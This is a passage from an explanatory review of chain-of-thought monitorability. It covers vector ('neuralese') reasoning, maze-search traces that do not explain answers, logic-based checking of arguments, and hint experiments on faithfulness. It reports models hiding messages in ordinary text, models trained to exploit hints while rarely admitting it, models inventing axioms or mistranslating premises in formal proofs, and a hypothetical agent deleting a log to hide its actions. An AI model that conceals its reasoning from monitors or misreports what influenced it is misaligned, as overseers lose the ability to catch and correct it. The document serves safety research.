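One argument for reasoning in vectors is that most written tokens only make the sentences fluent. Another is that a token holds little information. Geiping and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits. One of its vectors, with 16 bits for each of its 5,280 numbers, has room for 84,480 bits, though much of that may be noise. Geiping and colleagues also hope that vectors will capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. Later theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues supports Hao and colleagues' idea that a vector holding several paths can make some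 searches more efficient.

So far, the small models that researchers have examined don't show much of this extra power. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each round through the repeated layers adds to the waiting time and, with the usual way of storing earlier results, needs more memory. But Geiping and colleagues count lower memory use as an advantage of their model, because it doesn't need a very long written context. Which design needs less memory depends on the number of rounds and how much text they replace.

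The main argument against these designs is that they could make harmful plans harder to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this argument from a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and others, who argued that today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. If a harmful plan needs long reasoning, some of it must then appear in the text, where a person or another program can notice it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed written reasoning to do a task had trouble hiding their actions from a monitor. They add that a model could in theory learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A model that can do the same reasoning in vectors does not need to hide anything in its text.

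The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability tools provide as much insight. That condition excludes cases where reasoning in vectors makes a model better or cheaper, which is when a company will be most tempted to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* observes that companies adopted written reasoning to make their models more capable, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence.

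The disagreement is largely about how well tools for reading vectors could substitute for monitoring written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum thinks they could eventually match or surpass it. Redwood Research doubts they can fully replace it and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results give some reason for hope, but they come from small models that used six vectors to solve school problems. The results don't show whether anyone could read thousands of vectors in a model planning a long project.

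### What is public about frontier models

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. TechCrunch's account of the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), identifies the technique as recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood Research's work on serial depth, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

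Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Redwood says the cause is unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design. The reports don't establish how many rounds Astra uses, and that number could determine whether its depth is within today's usual range or far above it.

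Among open models that write out their reasoning, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. It finds the increased depth of one open model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning. It also classes Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because DiffusionGemma revises its text in repeated steps and passes vectors as well as words from one step to the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what those vectors encode.

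### Checks that need only the answer

A checker that examines only a model's final output works just as well when the model reasons in vectors. Examples include multiplying out the factors of 8051, checking the certificate for a greatest common divisor, and checking a Lean proof. Even if Astra did much of its reasoning about the Navier–Stokes code in vectors, that is no reason to doubt the kernel's result.

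The model still has to write enough for the checker to use. For the puzzle about Tom, the path from bompus to wumpus to zhorpus is a certificate, because a program can look up each link in the list of facts. If the model writes only "Tom is a zhorpus", the program has to search for a path itself, which is easy with a few dozen facts but slower with millions. A developer could solve this by training the model to write the path after it has finished reasoning in vectors. The path would then prove the answer even if the model had found the answer another way.

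Carmen's 70 minutes have no such certificate. When a model writes its steps, a program can check that 10 × 3 is 30, and a reader can check that multiplying 10 by 3 is the right step. If the model gives only the answer, they have to solve the problem again or recover a solution from the vectors with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method. A valid recovered solution would confirm the answer, but the method doesn't always find one.

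Written reasoning can also protect a formal check. A model looking for a bug in Lean's kernel might mention the bug in its chain of thought, and a monitor could then warn people before they relied on the proof. If the model finds the bug while reasoning in vectors, only the checkers can catch the false proof. When an answer has no formal checker, as with medical advice, people have been able to examine the model's written reasoning to learn how it reached the answer, though how much they can learn this way varies from case to case.

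## Search traces that can be checked but do not explain the answer

Written reasoning helps people judge an answer only if it is connected to how the model reached that answer. This connection is hard to test when the reasoning is in ordinary language, because readers can disagree about what a sentence means. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm, which a program can check one at a time.

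### Searching a maze with A*

The transformers had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid of cells, moving up, down, left or right. Before giving the path, they wrote a trace, which is a record of a search by the standard algorithm A*, published in 1968. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell it records g, the number of moves from the start, and h, the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It always explores the open cell with the lowest g + h next. Because h never exceeds the number of moves still needed, A* finds a shortest path.

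An example grid is three cells wide and two cells high, with columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left. The start is (1, 0), the goal is (2, 1), and (1, 1) is a wall. In a trace, "create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list.

| Written step | g | h | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| create (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | This is the start |
| close (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | The cell is on the open list |
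| create (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | The cell is free and next to (1, 0) |
| create (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | The cell is free and next to (1, 0) |
| close (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | The cell is on the open list |
| create (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | The cell is free and next to (2, 0) |
| close (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | The cell is on the open list and is the goal |

A* closes (2, 0) before (0, 0) because its total is 2 and not 4. The path is right, then up.

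The checker rejects "create (1, 1)" because that cell is a wall, and it rejects "close (2, 1)" if no earlier step created that cell. It also rejects a trace if it can't be parsed, closes a cell twice, never reaches the goal, or finds a different path from the one the network finally gives. It doesn't check whether open cells are closed in the right order, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would have carried out.

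### Correct paths after invalid searches

Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and paths. One network learned from mazes without loops and another from grids with randomly scattered walls. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the first network found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 2.3% of those paths followed an invalid trace. The second network found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 18.9% of those followed an invalid trace.

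The share rose when the search had to be longer than any in the training data. In an experiment with 50,000 loop-free mazes, the network solved only 16.2% of the hardest group, and 48.2% of its correct paths there followed an invalid trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably accompanied correct paths, every correct path would have a valid trace. This standard is strict, and the first network came close to meeting it on familiar mazes. A network may still rely on the valid parts of a flawed trace, just as a pupil who makes a mistake in the working but gets the right answer may have relied on the rest of the working.

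Their breakdown of errors contains stronger evidence. In about 8% of the first network's responses, the search broke no rules, but the network then gave a different path from the one the search had found. This happened in roughly one in six of its error-free searches.

After further training that rewarded only correct paths, the network trained on scattered walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network trained on loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98%.

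### Traces from other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so that each maze in the training data had its own correct path but the search trace from another maze. A network trained this way might output "close (2, 0)" for a maze in which (2, 0) is a wall. None of its traces was valid. The table shows how often each network found a correct path.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
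|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | From other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls | From other mazes | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Irrelevant traces helped about as much as correct ones on loop-free mazes, and much more than correct ones on caves and scattered walls. The result held when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the scattered-wall experiment with different random starting weights.

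A shuffled trace records a search of the wrong maze, but it may still help because it has the right format. Every token a network writes also gives the network another pass through its layers, in which it could work on the maze in its vectors. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same research group, suggests that the network may just need a consistent pattern to fit. An experiment that mixed correct and shuffled traces supports this. Accuracy fell when a few shuffled traces were added, rose again once their share passed a certain point, and matched or exceeded the original level when all the traces were shuffled.

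Other research suggests that a network can do much of this work without writing a search. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues reconstructed a whole maze from a small transformer's vectors at a single token. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports that a network of 8 million weights, trained with an objective other than the usual next-token prediction, solved 85.5% of 30 by 30 mazes without traces. A network almost twice as large, trained in the usual way and also without traces, solved 13.3%.

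A reader would take a step such as "close (2, 0)" as a record of progress through the maze being solved, but for the networks trained on shuffled traces it can't be one. The experiment provides less evidence about the networks trained on correct traces, which may use their traces even though other networks manage without correct ones. Testing this would require altering a step in a trace and checking whether the path changes accordingly, as researchers did with Haiku's features for addition.

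### From small networks to large ones

These networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were not trained on sentences. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text in which people's reasoning usually influences their conclusions, so its written steps might be more closely tied to its answers.

Valmeekam and colleagues began to test this question with Qwen3-8B, an open language model that they trained further on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the searches written in English. On new mazes of that kind, it scored at least 98% with correct traces, shuffled traces or no traces. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with shuffled ones. In caves, it scored 53.4% with correct traces, 61.5% with none and 38.1% with shuffled ones.

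Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model with shuffled traces did far better than it had before any training on mazes. But the model that learned from paths alone improved as much or more on nearly every kind of maze, so the shuffled traces don't explain the improvement. In this larger model, irrelevant traces were mostly useless or harmful, and correct ones helped in the long corridors. The researchers caution that Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

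So intermediate text can improve a network's answers without meaning what it seems to mean, but these experiments don't show how often that happens in large models. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that such text can have a meaning people understand, but they object to assuming that it does. For safety, they would rather check the answers.

### Translating an argument into logic

Most chains of thought have no A* checker. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a substitute that translates ordinary sentences into logic and gives them to a solver. It handles each sentence in turn:

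1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula.
2. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what the argument has already established, or contradicts it.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests again.
4. Optionally, a language model judges whether the premise is acceptable.

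In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. One sentence of the argument is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The facts established so far don't include his age, so the language model adds a common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. This means Charlie's age is at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. To test the sentence, the solver assumes the opposite, that he is over 18, and finds that no age satisfies both conditions, so the sentence follows.

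If the argument had said "at most 15", the solver would have found only that the sentence doesn't follow from the premise, since Charlie could be 16. Feng and colleagues say it would have found a contradiction, but an age of 10 satisfies both the sentence and the premise. A contradiction would need another premise, for instance that Charlie is at least 17. The sentence fails the check either way, but the slip shows how easily a reader can misjudge even a short argument that a solver would get right.

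Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and translate the arguments, Feng and colleagues got these results:

| Questions | Correct answers overall | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Passing is good evidence of a correct answer in the puzzles but adds less than three percentage points in biomedicine. Most arguments failed, usually because a sentence lacked adequate support. Others failed because they contained a contradiction or a sentence that the system couldn't translate.

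The model then revised its failed arguments using the solver's feedback, which mostly improved the arguments without improving the answers. The share of arguments that passed rose to 60.1% for the puzzles, 33.4% for biomedicine and 25.2% for tax law, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points in each.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step while the model is still writing and make the model replace any step that scores too low. They tested this with seven models on eight sets of questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on one set of logic puzzles rose from 54.3% to 79.9%, so better steps can lead to better answers. But on LogiQA, an exam-style set, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5% even though the share of its steps that failed the check fell from 46% to 16%. With Gemini 2.5 on a third set, the share of unverified steps fell from 76%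 to 28% and accuracy barely changed.

Both methods depend on a language model to translate the sentences and supply the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove only that the translated argument follows from the premises, not that the original wording or the premises are right. If the model supplied the premise "Charlie qualifies for everything", the solver would accept the conclusion at once. In the tax cases, another language model reviewed the common-sense premises and rated 83.9% of them acceptable.

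*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for models that mistranslate a problem to make it easier to prove. This was rare when a model wrote the translation and the Lean proof together. When translation and proof were separate stages, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, which can be detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model judge did not detect the errors.

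Some models now reason in the solver's language from the start. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that write complete programs for a solver, read its output, and repair the programs before answering. The agents' reasoning no longer has to be translated into the solver's language, but the question still does, and Ganguly and colleagues warn that a program can run successfully without having the right meaning.

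### Whether the argument produced the answer

If Charlie's argument passes and the translation and premises are correct, then Charlie qualifies. But the model may have reached that answer for reasons other than his age and where he lives. For example, if the question included the remark "I'm fairly sure he qualifies", the model might have based its answer on that remark and written the argument afterwards.

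Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added. If the model answers B the first time and C after reading that a professor favours C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would include the hint as a reason.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rate was below 2% when a model had been trained to exploit hints for reward. Chains of thought tended to be longer when the model did not acknowledge the hint, so a longer chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it.

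Young ran similar tests on 12 open models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure how often the models acknowledged the hint. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the argument relied on the hint. The second searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

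| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two procedures judged the same responses, yet their results differ by more than 40 percentage points on the professor hint. A model that writes "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues for C has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

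Some switches may also be unrelated to the hint's content, because any change in wording can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. The model then has nothing to acknowledge, and counting these switches makes the measured rate of acknowledgment lower than the true one. These problems make a single rate hard to interpret, but in both studies many answers changed with a hint without the model acknowledging it in its reasoning.

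People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Models also give contradictory answers without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that justify the same answer to logically opposed questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time.

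For the newest models, the public evidence comes mostly from their developers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed it up to mid-October 2026. They distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each of which needs a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hints can reveal this.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation, as with the shuffled mazes. Researchers can test for this by altering or removing the text.
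- The exact wording carries a hidden message. Paraphrasing the text should then make the model perform worse.

No leading developer publishes results for all three. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's, and that the model is substantially better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly report such tests. The companies use different methods, so their results don't show whose models are the most faithful.

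Models are also becoming less dependent on written steps. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) found that GPT-5.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people a little over three minutes, without writing any reasoning. They estimate that the length of tasks models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year for six years. For tasks this short, a model's written argument may be valid yet have played no part in producing its answer.

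Letting the argument compute the answer is one way to link them. In Faithful CoT, which Young describes, a language model turns a question into a program and a computer runs it. The program's output is the answer, so the written steps certainly produced it. This doesn't explain how the model came up with the program, and many questions can't be turned into programs.

### When a valid argument is enough

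When people can check a deduction in full, they don't need to know what led the model to write it, because a valid argument from true premises justifies its conclusion. For example, they can rely on the numbers 1 and −1 as proof that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 without knowing how a transformer found them. Similarly, if Charlie's birth year, his home and the benefit rule are as stated, he qualifies, even if the model would have answered yes for anyone.

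The hint experiments are consistent with this. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so apart from mistakes in the answer key, every argument for one of them must have contained a false premise or a bad step. A reader who could check everything would have found the error. Likewise, the two arguments about the rivers can't both be sound. But people usually read an explanation because they can't check everything, and then they rely partly on the explanation matching how the model reasoned.

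The reply fails for arguments that depend on the balance of evidence, because further true premises can undermine their conclusions, while a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. Suppose a model recommends a drug and accurately describes three trials in which it worked. The recommendation is much weaker if the model left out five trials in which the drug failed, and checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. A reader who knew that a remark in the prompt had led to the recommendation would know to look for missing trials.

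A valid argument is also evidence only for the answer it supports. If a model follows hints and the hint happens to be right, its argument may be flawless, but the quality of that argument does not show whether the model will answer correctly when a hint is wrong.

People who monitor a model for misconduct want to know what caused its actions. An agent that deletes a log file might correctly explain that the disk was nearly full and that deleting the file would free space. If it deleted the file to hide what it had done, the explanation is true, but the monitor still doesn't know why the agent deleted the file. Young cites an argument by Baker and others that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without matching the model's computation exactly, as long as signs of misconduct tend to appear in it. That requirement is much weaker than full faithfulness, but the models that Anthropic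 had trained to exploit hints didn't meet it, because they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.
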